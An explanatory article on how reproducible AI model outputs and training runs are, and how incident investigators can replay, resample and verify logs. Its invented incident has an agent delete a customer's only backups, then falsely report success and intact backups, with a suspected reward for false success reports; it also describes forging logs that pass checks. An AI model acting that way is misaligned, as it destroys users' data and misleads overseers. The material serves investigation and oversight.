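# How reproducible AI model behavior is, and what that means for investigating incidents

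## What reproducing a model's behavior means and what investigators need from it

Reproducibility is the degree to which repeating a procedure gives the same result. For an AI model, the procedure may be running the finished model on a prompt or training the model from the beginning. Neither reliably gives the same result. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and two training runs that follow the same recipe usually produce different models, which may also behave differently.

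Reproducibility matters to scientists who check one another's results and to anyone investigating why an AI system caused harm. When a conventional program fails, an engineer can often run it again on the same input and watch the fault recur. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a similar task for investigators of AI systems, who must establish what happened, explain why the system behaved as it did, and trace the harm to a particular component or supplier. They also warn that the behavior may not recur on replay, even when the investigator has preserved the evidence faithfully. How serious that is depends on where the randomness comes from and how close a match the investigator needs.

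### How a model is trained

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Before training, a program sets the weights to random values from a pseudo-random number generator. This algorithm turns one starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same generator produces the same sequence when given the same seed.

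Training then changes the weights in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples from the training data, measures how badly the model predicts them, and computes for every weight how fast the error grows as that weight grows. It then moves the weight a little the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, g(w_t, B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $g$ for the computed rates (the gradient) and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Each gradient depends on weights shaped by all earlier batches, so the resulting weights depend on the sequence of the examples, called the data order, as well as on the examples themselves. Most developers use a refined rule that also keeps running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer's state. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and it must include the optimizer's state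 for training to resume exactly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI, outlines the stages of this process. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text and other material, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on smaller, selected datasets. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the good ones more likely. This last stage makes training harder to repeat because the model learns from its own random output, so a different output early on changes what it learns from later.

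### How a model writes and acts

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For the text so far, called the context, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually pick. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, work through a toy case in which a customer-support model has only four possible next tokens:

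| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

To pick a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and draws a pseudo-random number in that range. At T = 1, a draw of 0.70 falls just past the lookup's stretch of the line and selects escalation. At T = 0.5, the lookup's stretch is longer, so the same draw selects the lookup. The software then appends the chosen token to the context, and the network scores the vocabulary again for the longer text. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, here the lookup. Most software treats a temperature of zero as a request for greedy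 decoding, because the formula is undefined at zero.

A model's network computes the same probabilities whenever the weights, context and arithmetic are the same, and sampling from those probabilities with the same seed produces the same text. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script for checking this with two copies of GPT-2, a small older model. Run on an ordinary processor with the same seed, both copies should produce the same text.

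An agent is a model run in a loop by ordinary software called scaffolding. The scaffolding finds a command in the model's output, executes it with a tool such as a file browser or a database, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning and tool calls, and a transcript is the stored record of it. A different token may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change an agent's database query from "active" customers to "active and pending" ones, to take an example from Hydari and Iqbal. The chance of such a difference grows with the number of choices. If a rollout contains fifty independent choices, each with a 1 percent chance of going another way, the agent follows its usual path to the end only about 60 percent of the time. Tool results can also differ between rollouts because web pages change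 and servers time out, and fixing the random seed does not prevent this.

### Chosen and incidental randomness

Developers add some of this randomness on purpose, because shuffled data tends to train better models and sampled text is often less repetitive than greedy text. The rest is a side effect of hardware, server load and networks. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) follows earlier researchers in making this distinction for training, and calls the two kinds algorithmic and implementation sources. "Chosen" and "incidental" are plainer names, and the distinction extends easily to generation and to agents.

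| Stage | Chosen randomness | Incidental randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Values drawn from a seed | Generators that differ between chips |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Data order; random alterations of examples; dropout, which blanks out random parts of the network | Order in which chips add numbers; automatic selection of calculation routines; data order that shifts with the number of machines |
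| Reinforcement learning | Selection of tasks; sampling of the model's attempts | All of the above, plus the timing of tools and servers |
| Generating text | Sampling of tokens | Server load; type of chip; software version |
| Acting as an agent | Sampling at every call to the model | Changed files and web pages; network delays; timeouts and retries |

A developer can record a seed and reuse it, but incidental randomness has no seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, examined a library of low-level routines for neural networks and found that they could not seed its randomness. They could only switch it off, which reduced speed by roughly 15 percent. In one test, the effect on a single operation was only 0.003 percent, but training involves a vast number of such operations, and by the end all the sources of randomness they examined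 had affected the results to a similar degree.

Incidental randomness also explains why commercial services give varying answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load, because the number of requests a server processes together changes how its chips round their sums. Users can't control that number and normally have no record of it.

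### Three standards of reproduction

The strictest standard is exact replay, in which a repeated run of the model gives the same tokens, or a repeated training run gives the same weights, bit for bit. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on measuring and serving language models, recommends exact replay for forensic audits and debugging, and lists what a developer must have recorded to attempt it. The list includes the random-number state, the exact version of the weights, the prompt down to the byte, the software and driver versions, the type and number of chips, whatever the server had stored from earlier requests, and the other requests in the same batch. According to Verma, recording everything on the list still doesn't guarantee an exact replay, but it makes the known differences visible, so that an engineer can work out why a replay failed.

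Many software packages have a "deterministic mode", but a deterministic computation may still give different results on different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, separate two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software and inputs. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives those bits on different hardware. Rounding is one reason a deterministic computation may not be bitwise reproducible. Another is that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip turn the same seed into three different sequences of random numbers, because each platform has its own generator. Standard data-loading software also changes the order of the training examples when the number of machines changes. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely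 used training library, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. So only someone who still has the same kind of machine and the same software can replay a deterministic run. An outside auditor may have neither, and after three years the developer may not have them either.

A looser standard requires only that the behavior occur about as often, within a stated margin, even if the text differs from run to run. Investigators can check this by resampling, which means running the model many times from the same starting point and counting how often the behavior appears. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper that argues against making inference deterministic, holds that many safety questions concern this frequency, because one stable greedy answer can look benign while a sizeable share of sampled answers is unsafe. In the toy support model, for example,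 greedy decoding never denies the request, but sampling at T = 1 produces a denial about once in fifty draws. Exact replay of a bad rollout doesn't show the frequency either, since it produces the same rollout whether the odds were one in two or one in a million. Exact replay is still useful, because an investigator may have to establish what one particular rollout contained, and a frequency describes only the model's tendencies.

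The third standard is that repeating the training produces the same kind of model. Someone retrains from the same recipe and checks whether the new model resembles the old one in its abilities and its misbehavior. According to Donaghy and colleagues, a published recipe and dataset ordinarily allow no more than this, because the repeated run ends in slightly different weights. What counts as "the same kind" depends on how much repeated runs differ from one another. Coakley and Gundersen trained image-recognition and forecasting models 100 times per experiment with different seeds, and they treat performance as a distribution instead of a single value. A difference between a retrained model and the original may therefore be only ordinary run-to-run variation.

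### An invented incident and four questions about it

The following case is invented. A software company trains a language model and sells an agent that maintains customers' servers. One customer's disk is nearly full, and an employee asks the agent to free some space without removing anything the business needs. The agent lists the folders and queries the backup service, which times out. It then deletes a folder that holds the customer's only backups, and reports that the cleanup succeeded and that all backups are intact. The customer discovers the loss nine days later.

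The developer kept these artifacts, meaning anything an investigator could use:

- the transcript, with the prompt, the model's reasoning, every tool call and result, and the times;
- the weights of the deployed model, its temperature setting (1.0), the scaffolding code and the version of the serving software;
- the training code, its settings and seeds, and the fine-tuning data;
- two checkpoints, from the end of pretraining and the end of fine-tuning, both without the optimizer's state.

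It did not keep the seed for token sampling, the other requests on the server that night, a snapshot of the customer's disk, or the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The archive is still fairly good. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers retain complete logs, exact versions and settings, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. By that standard, the main gaps are the seed and the disk snapshot. An outside investigator might see much less of the archive than the developer does.

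Investigators can mostly establish what happened from good records, without reproducing the model's behavior. The transcript contains the delete command and the false report. Exact replay becomes useful if the transcript has gaps or someone disputes it, because identical output from the archived weights would be strong evidence that this model produced the text. The developer cannot count on getting identical output without the sampling seed and the other requests the server was processing at the time. Replay also would not recover the contents of the deleted folder.

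To estimate how likely the deletion was, the investigator needs the same frequency. The developer can restore the context as it stood just before the deletion, let the model continue a thousand times, and count the deletions. Four hundred would mean a defect that is bound to affect other customers, while one would suggest a rare failure, though even a rare failure can recur often in a product with millions of users. The choice of starting point affects the count, because a run that begins with the employee's first message may never reach the timeout. Once a new run issues a command that the original did not, someone has to simulate the result, which is hard because the developer has no copy of the disk.

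To find out what in the situation prompted the behavior, investigators need to know how often it occurs in the original context and how often it occurs after a single change, such as replacing the timeout with a normal reply from the backup service. A fall in deletions from 40 percent to 2 percent would implicate the timeout. Ezell and colleagues call such causes contextual factors, as distinct from system factors, such as training data and scaffolding, and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misreading an input. The model's written reasoning may suggest which change to try first, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process behind the action, so the suggestion still needs to be tested.

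Investigators may also need to know what in training produced the behavior. Suppose the developer suspects that reinforcement learning rewarded the model whenever it reported success, whether or not the report was true. The direct test is to repeat that stage from the fine-tuning checkpoint with a corrected reward, then compare how often the old and new models report falsely. Retraining needs to produce the same kind of model, and the developer also needs several runs with the original reward to measure how much the results vary. If those unchanged runs produced false-report rates anywhere between 5 and 40 percent, a single corrected run at 10 percent would show little about whether the reward was the cause. An exact replay of the original training would only check whether the declared code and data produce the deployed weights. It repeats every possible cause at once, so it cannot isolate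 the effect of the reward.

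## Numerical analysis of why one model answers the same prompt differently

A model can answer the same prompt differently even under greedy decoding, because computers round their sums and a server does not always add the same numbers in the same order.

### How a rounding error becomes a different word

Computers hold fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines illustrates the consequence with a format that keeps three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the format only has room for 1,250. Because of this rounding, the result of a longer sum depends on the order of the additions. In an ordinary programming language:

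$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$
$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change the result when added to $10^{20}$, so it is lost. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, shuffled and summed them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and every number in the product is a sum, often of thousands of terms. Models normally run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. A kernel, the program that carries out one operation on a GPU, divides the work among the cores and sets the order in which they add the terms. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) represents this order as a tree in which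 every fork is one addition. Two kernels give the same bits if their trees match, apart from swapped inputs, because a + b and b + a round to the same value. The precision of the partial sums and when the kernel rounds them also matter, but the paper finds that the order matters most.

Most serving software leaves the choice of kernel to a library such as Nvidia's cuBLAS, which holds many kernels for the same multiplication and picks a fast one for the size of the matrices. That size depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. A small batch has too few separate sums to occupy all the cores, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores, whereas a large batch has enough sums for each core to compute whole ones. The additions for the same request therefore happen in a different order on a busy server than on a quiet one, and the logits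 come out slightly different.

Usually this has no effect on the text, because one token is well ahead of the rest. The trouble comes when two tokens are nearly tied. Many models store their numbers in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are $2^4/2^7 = 0.125$ apart, so a logit near 20 can be 20 or 20.125 but nothing in between. The kernel adds up the terms at higher precision and rounds the total when it stores it. Here is an invented case with two tokens, A and B:

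| Server | A before rounding | A stored | B before rounding | B stored | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20.064 | 20.125 | 20.061 | 20.000 | A |
| Busy | 20.061 | 20.000 | 20.064 | 20.125 | B |

Changing the order of addition changed the sum by only 0.003, but the two results lay on either side of 20.0625, the midpoint between two storable values, so rounding turned a difference of 0.003 into one of 0.125. If B's logit had been 19.2, A would have led both times. A gap of 0.125 corresponds to odds of about 53 to 47 at a temperature of 1, so the two tokens were nearly equally likely. Greedy decoding hides this because it always picks the token with the higher logit, however small the lead.

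Once one token differs between two runs, the model continues from a different context, and nothing makes the two texts converge again. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier measurements of this divergence by Yuan and colleagues. Where two texts generated with greedy decoding diverged, the probabilities of the top two tokens were within a fraction of a percent of each other. For models that write out long reasoning, the texts diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

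Fixing the seed doesn't prevent different answers either. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, put exam questions to four models in batches of varying size and content, on GPUs from Nvidia and Huawei, and recorded the token probabilities instead of the text. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed between runs, while those from 0.1 to 0.9 changed noticeably, by similar amounts for all four models. In the toy customer-support model described earlier, a draw below 0.637 selected the order lookup. Suppose rounding moves that boundary to 0.642. With the same seed, a draw of 0.640 would then select the lookup instead of escalation. A shift of 0.005 changes the result of about one draw in 200, so a response containing 200 such choices, each with the same shift, would change about 63 percent of the time.

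### Why server load is the main cause

In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to a sentence about where Feynman was born. At token 103, 992 completions continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The other differences arose at later points where candidate tokens were tied.

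Thinking Machines found that changing the batch can change the result of a matrix multiplication. A row of numbers multiplied alone came out different from the same row multiplied in a batch of 2,048, though each result was the same on every run. Many engineers had attributed varying answers to the timing of the GPU's cores. Some kernels use atomic additions, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions can differ on every run. Thinking Machines rejected this explanation because a forward pass, one run of the network over the context, normally contains no atomic additions. It also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time, even though many cores were working at once.

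The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests would get the same answers, but the set changes with the load. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load changed the final answers to 33 of 1,319 school math problems.

The remedy is batch invariance, which means using kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines rewrote three operations that involve long sums. For matrix multiplication, it used one kernel configuration for all sizes. Attention, where the network combines information from earlier tokens, was harder because a long context has to be split among cores for speed. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 because four cores are free, and into a different number at another time. The rewritten kernel always cuts after every 256 tokens,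 which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232 regardless of how many cores are free. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

### What deterministic serving costs

Open-source serving programs soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, one of the most widely used of these programs. In 50 trials that mixed prompts of different lengths in one batch, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs where there should have been one, and the deterministic mode always produced one. PyTorch's usual sampling routine is not reproducible when requests share a batch, even with a fixed seed, so LMSYS replaced it with one that computes the random numbers from a seed that can be set for each request.

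All of this slows the server down, but the published figures measure different things. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a method with less overhead, notes that if one request in a batch needs determinism, the whole batch has to go through the slower kernels. Averages can hide this slowdown.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% | Speed lost in matrix multiplication alone, compared with cuBLAS | Thinking Machines |
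| 61.5% | Extra time to answer 1,000 requests with about 100 tokens each (42 seconds against 26) in the serving program vLLM | Thinking Machines |
| 34.35% | Extra time to answer 256 requests in SGLang, averaged over three text lengths (1,024 to 8,192 tokens) and two attention kernels | LMSYS |
| 56% | Fall in the output of a whole batch when a single request in it needs determinism | *LLM-42* |
| 4–17% | Extra time per output token with *Detent*, tuned in advance to the expected load | Xin and colleagues |

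LMSYS presents its 34.35 percent as an improvement on the 61.5 percent. Part of the difference may come from better kernels, but the two tests also used different serving programs and very different text lengths, so the figures do not show how much. The most encouraging result, in the last row, comes from Xin and colleagues. They observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the output depends on the batch because the software uses it to choose which kernel to run. Their system keeps the fast kernels and holds constant the few values that determine this choice. On the two larger models they tested, each spread over four GPUs, the existing deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

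In January 2026, *LLM-42* described deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification, and LMSYS recommends its own deterministic mode for those purposes. For most providers, an investigator should therefore assume that the incident happened on a server in its ordinary, faster mode. DeepSeek may be an exception. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its V4 models, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole path from pretraining to inference. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS, which cannot give batch invariance, with its own library. For attention, it wrote one kernel that handles a text on a single core and another that spreads it over several, and designed the second to add in exactly the same order as the first. The report calls the resulting overhead negligible when the model is writing, and finds that the new matrix multiplication matches or beats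 the usual batch-dependent technique in most major scenarios. However, because these kernels are part of DeepSeek's software, another company that runs the same weights on a standard server does not automatically get batch invariance.

### Identical bits from ordinary servers

An investigator may not need a deterministic mode. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) looked for the conditions under which repeated runs of a model match exactly, using unmodified copies of vLLM and the Hugging Face Transformers library with no determinism settings switched on. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was interested in treaties between rival nations, where an inspector must check what a distrusted party's computers have been doing. An investigator who suspects that a log is incomplete or altered faces much the same technical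 problem.

Repeated runs gave identical bits once five things were the same:

- the GPU model;
- the software versions;
- the quantization, meaning the low-precision format to which the developer has compressed the weights, and the kernel that reads it;
- the tensor parallelism, meaning the number of GPUs among which the server splits each matrix;
- the batch size.

Most tests used prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Cankaya compared the tokens' log-probabilities and, where the software exposed them, the network's intermediate values. GPUs of the same model were interchangeable, even when rented from different companies. In one test of seven Nvidia products, two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 gave bit-for-bit identical results, but the A100's results differed from the H100's.

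The results depended on the number and shape of the other requests, never on their contents. But when the server was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, the results were the same at every batch size tested, apparently because the library used the same kernel each time. When the model was writing, neighboring batch sizes such as four and five occasionally gave the same bits, but this became rarer as the text grew. The effect of software updates also varied. Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, changed nothing on an A100, whereas moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the intermediate values by 1 to 5 percent.

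The exception was atomic addition, which Cankaya found in certain kernels for compressed weights. A copy of Qwen3-8B in one compressed format gave identical results across repeated runs with vLLM's default kernel. When that kernel was switched off, vLLM used an older one that relies on atomic additions, and the results differed between runs. Among the full models tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking was affected. Exact replay is impossible on such a server, however much is logged, because nobody can record the order in which the cores finished.

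Cankaya also reproduced GPU results on ordinary processors, using an emulator that imitates each rounding step of the Nvidia hardware. On the A100, for example, the matrix circuits add eight products at a time to a running total and cut off the digits that do not fit a 26-bit window. For exponentials and similar functions, where the chip uses an undocumented approximation, Cankaya ran the possible inputs through the chip and stored the outputs, in one case in a 4-gigabyte table. The emulator matched all roughly 71 million numbers captured from one attention block of a small model, Qwen3-4B. It also matched a full pass through all 36 of the model's blocks on shorter texts. It failed in one known situation, on an H100 with very short texts, where cuBLAS sometimes uses a proprietary kernel that Cankaya had not modeled.

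Emulation could help an investigator who arrives after the original GPUs are gone. It is slow, but one incident involves little text. Based on Cankaya's estimates of processor speed and overhead, a single server processor would need on the order of ten minutes to emulate a 6,000-token exchange with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. The emulator cannot yet run such a model. It handles only networks that use all their weights for every token, while most leading models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through a small part of the network. Cankaya inspected the code of one mixture-of-experts model and found no arithmetic that the emulator doesn't support, but has not extended the emulator to run it.

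Closed libraries are another obstacle to replay, since Nvidia does not publish the arithmetic inside cuBLAS. Yang and colleagues worked it out by experiment and wrote their own kernels, which match cuBLAS bit for bit on three recent Nvidia GPUs, except in cases affected by what they identify as a cuBLAS bug. They also note that the graphics driver sometimes does the final step of compiling a program for the chip, so a driver update can change the bits of the result even if the program is unchanged.

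### Results that survive a change of hardware

Some researchers are trying to shorten the list of conditions instead of recording them. Tensor parallelism is a common reason why results differ between two installations of the same model. Suppose a sum has eight terms. One GPU may add them from left to right:

$$((((((p_1+p_2)+p_3)+p_4)+p_5)+p_6)+p_7)+p_8$$

Two GPUs each add four terms and then combine the halves:

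$$(((p_1+p_2)+p_3)+p_4)+(((p_5+p_6)+p_7)+p_8)$$

The brackets are different, so the rounding is different, and batch-invariant kernels do nothing about it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, make every installation add in pairs, then pairs of pairs, as in a knockout tournament:

$$((p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4))+((p_5+p_6)+(p_7+p_8))$$

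One GPU can add all eight numbers, or two or four GPUs can split them equally, without changing how the additions are grouped. Zhang and colleagues tested kernels that fix the grouping this way, using 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs with a fixed seed. On competition math problems, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem with ordinary kernels, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels and exactly one with the new kernels. The new kernels, which had not yet been optimized, took 22 to 63 percent longer to produce answers than ordinary ones.

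Identical results are harder to get across different GPU models, because their matrix circuits round differently from one generation to the next. Cooper and colleagues instead use the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic, which follows a published standard to the last bit, and fix the order of addition for each matrix size. They also rule out the usual practice of tuning kernels to each device. The same tuning search, run on an A100, an L40S and an H100, chose the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix sizes. With these changes, the network's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic takes place, gave identical bits on all three GPUs in all seven test cases. LayerCast, an earlier method that only raises the precision of the arithmetic, did so in none. Cooper and colleagues did not rewrite attention or the remaining operations, so those could still produce differences.

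The standard template for Llama 3.2 also caused variation unrelated to arithmetic, because it inserts the current date into the prompt. When the tests ran past midnight, two GPUs received slightly different prompts, and up to 37.6 percent of prompts falsely appeared to show a hardware effect. An investigator who replays a year-old request through the same template would make the same mistake of comparing responses to different prompts.

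### What to log for exact replay of one response

Cankaya lists the conditions that affect the arithmetic and deliberately leaves out the sampling settings. Xin and colleagues add the sampling seed and the state of the prefix cache, in which a server keeps its work on earlier text so that it need not repeat it. With the driver and the date as well, a developer who wants to replay one recorded response on an ordinary server has to keep:

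1. the complete input as token numbers, after the software has added the system prompt, tool descriptions and date;
2. the exact weights, in the compressed format that the server used;
3. the GPU model, and how the server divided the model among GPUs, both for reading the prompt and for writing the answer;
4. the versions of the serving program, PyTorch, CUDA, the attention and quantization kernels and the driver, along with any custom kernels and all settings;
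5. the batch size at every forward pass and, if the server mixes requests that are reading with requests that are writing, the stage and length of each one;
6. how much of the prompt came from the prefix cache, and where the server cut a long prompt into chunks;
7. the temperature and any other sampling settings, the sampling routine, the seed, and the position in the random sequence at which the response began;
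8. the output as token numbers, preferably with the log-probabilities, so that there is something to compare the replay with.

Most of these stay the same for weeks, so the developer can record them once per deployment. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number per forward pass. The contents of the other requests don't matter, so the developer doesn't have to keep other customers' prompts, which would raise privacy problems. If the server uses batch-invariant kernels, the developer doesn't need to record batch sizes, and the method in *Detent* removes the dependence on the cache as well. The developer also doesn't need to record a seed for greedy responses.

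Each call an agent makes to the model produces a separate response with its own record. The replay takes the tool results from the transcript, so investigators can check what the model wrote without restoring the customer's disk. In the hypothetical backup case, the company lacks the batch sizes and the seed, but it can still test whether the deletion command is consistent with the model's weights.

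### Checking a log against the claimed weights

The investigator feeds the recorded tokens back into the model instead of having it generate new ones. At each position, the model receives the prompt and the recorded response up to that point, and computes the probability of the next recorded token. Because the context always comes from the record, a small numerical difference at one position cannot change the text that follows. The calculation does not need the seed.

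If the developer stored the original log-probabilities and everything else on the list, the new values must match them bit for bit. Cankaya proposes a more compact substitute for the log-probabilities, a cryptographic hash (a short digest) of the network's intermediate values at the last layer and last token. Those values depend on the entire computation before them, so a match is strong evidence that the claimed weights processed exactly this text. A mismatch is harder to interpret because either an unrecorded driver update or a swapped model could cause it.

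The investigator must also reproduce how the server originally processed the text. A server reads a prompt many tokens at a time but writes one token at a time, and uses different kernels for the two. If the investigator runs the whole transcript through the model at once, which is fast and natural, the numbers behind the response are added in a different order. Xin and colleagues measured the effect in reinforcement learning, where the training software routinely recomputes the probabilities of text that a server just wrote. With standard software, the probabilities matched bit for bit for only 1 to 47.7 percent of tokens.

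When the list is incomplete, the investigator has to accept approximate agreement and ask which differences could go undetected within the margin. Cankaya recomputed A100 results on an H100, and H100 results on an A100, with one setting deliberately wrong. The table gives the resulting discrepancy divided by the discrepancy caused by the change of GPU alone. A value near 1 means the wrong setting could not be detected.

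| What differed from the claim | Discrepancy while reading | Discrepancy while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Compression format of the weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Type of attention kernel | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Kernel for the same compressed weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each matrix | 0.90 | not measured |

The last three rows are a serious gap for a treaty inspector, because an unreported batch size could conceal extra computation. They matter less in an incident investigation, where the usual question is whether the deployed model wrote the text. Results differ far more between two compressed versions of the same model than between two GPUs, and a model with different training would probably be at least as easy to distinguish.

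Often the developer has kept the text but no log-probabilities. If the developer kept the seed, the investigator can repeat the draw at every position and check whether it selects the recorded token. With the right weights, it should do so nearly everywhere, failing only where the draw falls close to a boundary between two tokens. Without the seed, the investigator can only compute the probability of each recorded token, which can expose crude tampering. If someone pasted in a sentence in which ten tokens in a row each had a probability of one in a thousand, the model would have written it about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. A careful edit can go undetected, especially where several tokens had similar probabilities, and in an agent's transcript, replacing one token with another plausible one may turn a harmless command into a destructive one.

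Someone who has the weights can also forge a record that passes all of these tests, by running the model on the real prompt until it produces an innocent response, then saving that response with its seed and log-probabilities. Replay would confirm that the model can produce that response, but not that the customer received it. To rule out such a forgery, investigators need a copy or hash of the original response that left the developer's control at the time, such as the customer's own log.

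Where an investigator doubts a developer's logs in general, random checks are effective. If a share $p$ of the records is false and the investigator recomputes $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks find one about 96 percent of the time, however large the archive is.

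## Repeated sampling of a fixed model and what it reveals about an incident

A log covers only one response, even if it passes every check. To learn whether the model would usually have responded that way, an investigator has to run the same weights many times. Most studies that do this measure how much benchmark scores vary, but an investigator can apply the method to a single moment in an incident.

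### How much scores vary

Differences in hardware and server load are enough to change a model's score. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) tested four small models on math and programming problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always with greedy decoding. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers, was tested on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, or almost three problems. The length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem. Two models that answer without long reasoning varied by only about 2 points in accuracy.

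On a larger set of 500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by only 1 point, but its text diverged on more than 90 percent of the problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the text diverged on 2.2 percent. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the number of GPUs, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME problems varied by more than 4 percent. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different text from the same model on the same hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats. An investigator who reruns a model should therefore use the format that the developer deployed.

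At temperatures above zero, random draws add variation, but averaging over many runs removes most of it. Yuan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and compared average accuracy on AIME across six setups. The standard deviation of these averages was up to 1.9 points with 16 runs per problem and up to 0.9 with 64. The researchers attribute the spread largely to limited numerical precision, but 32-bit arithmetic did not consistently reduce it on these problems, so much of it was probably ordinary sampling noise. The exact GPU and batch size therefore matter far less for estimating how often a behavior occurs than for replaying a run exactly.

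### Refusals that flip between runs

When a model receives the same request repeatedly, its decision often changes, which matters more than small changes in wording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model graded each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one grade over the 20 runs. The share was 5 to 12 percent over the five runs at temperature 0, and 13 to 24 percent over the five at temperature 1.0. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen suggests that decisions vary where it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

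Larsen traced at least 9 of one model's 81 flips at temperature zero to grader errors, and switching graders raised the overall share for Llama 3.1 8B from 27 to 32 percent.

Five runs per temperature can still miss rare behavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

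| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

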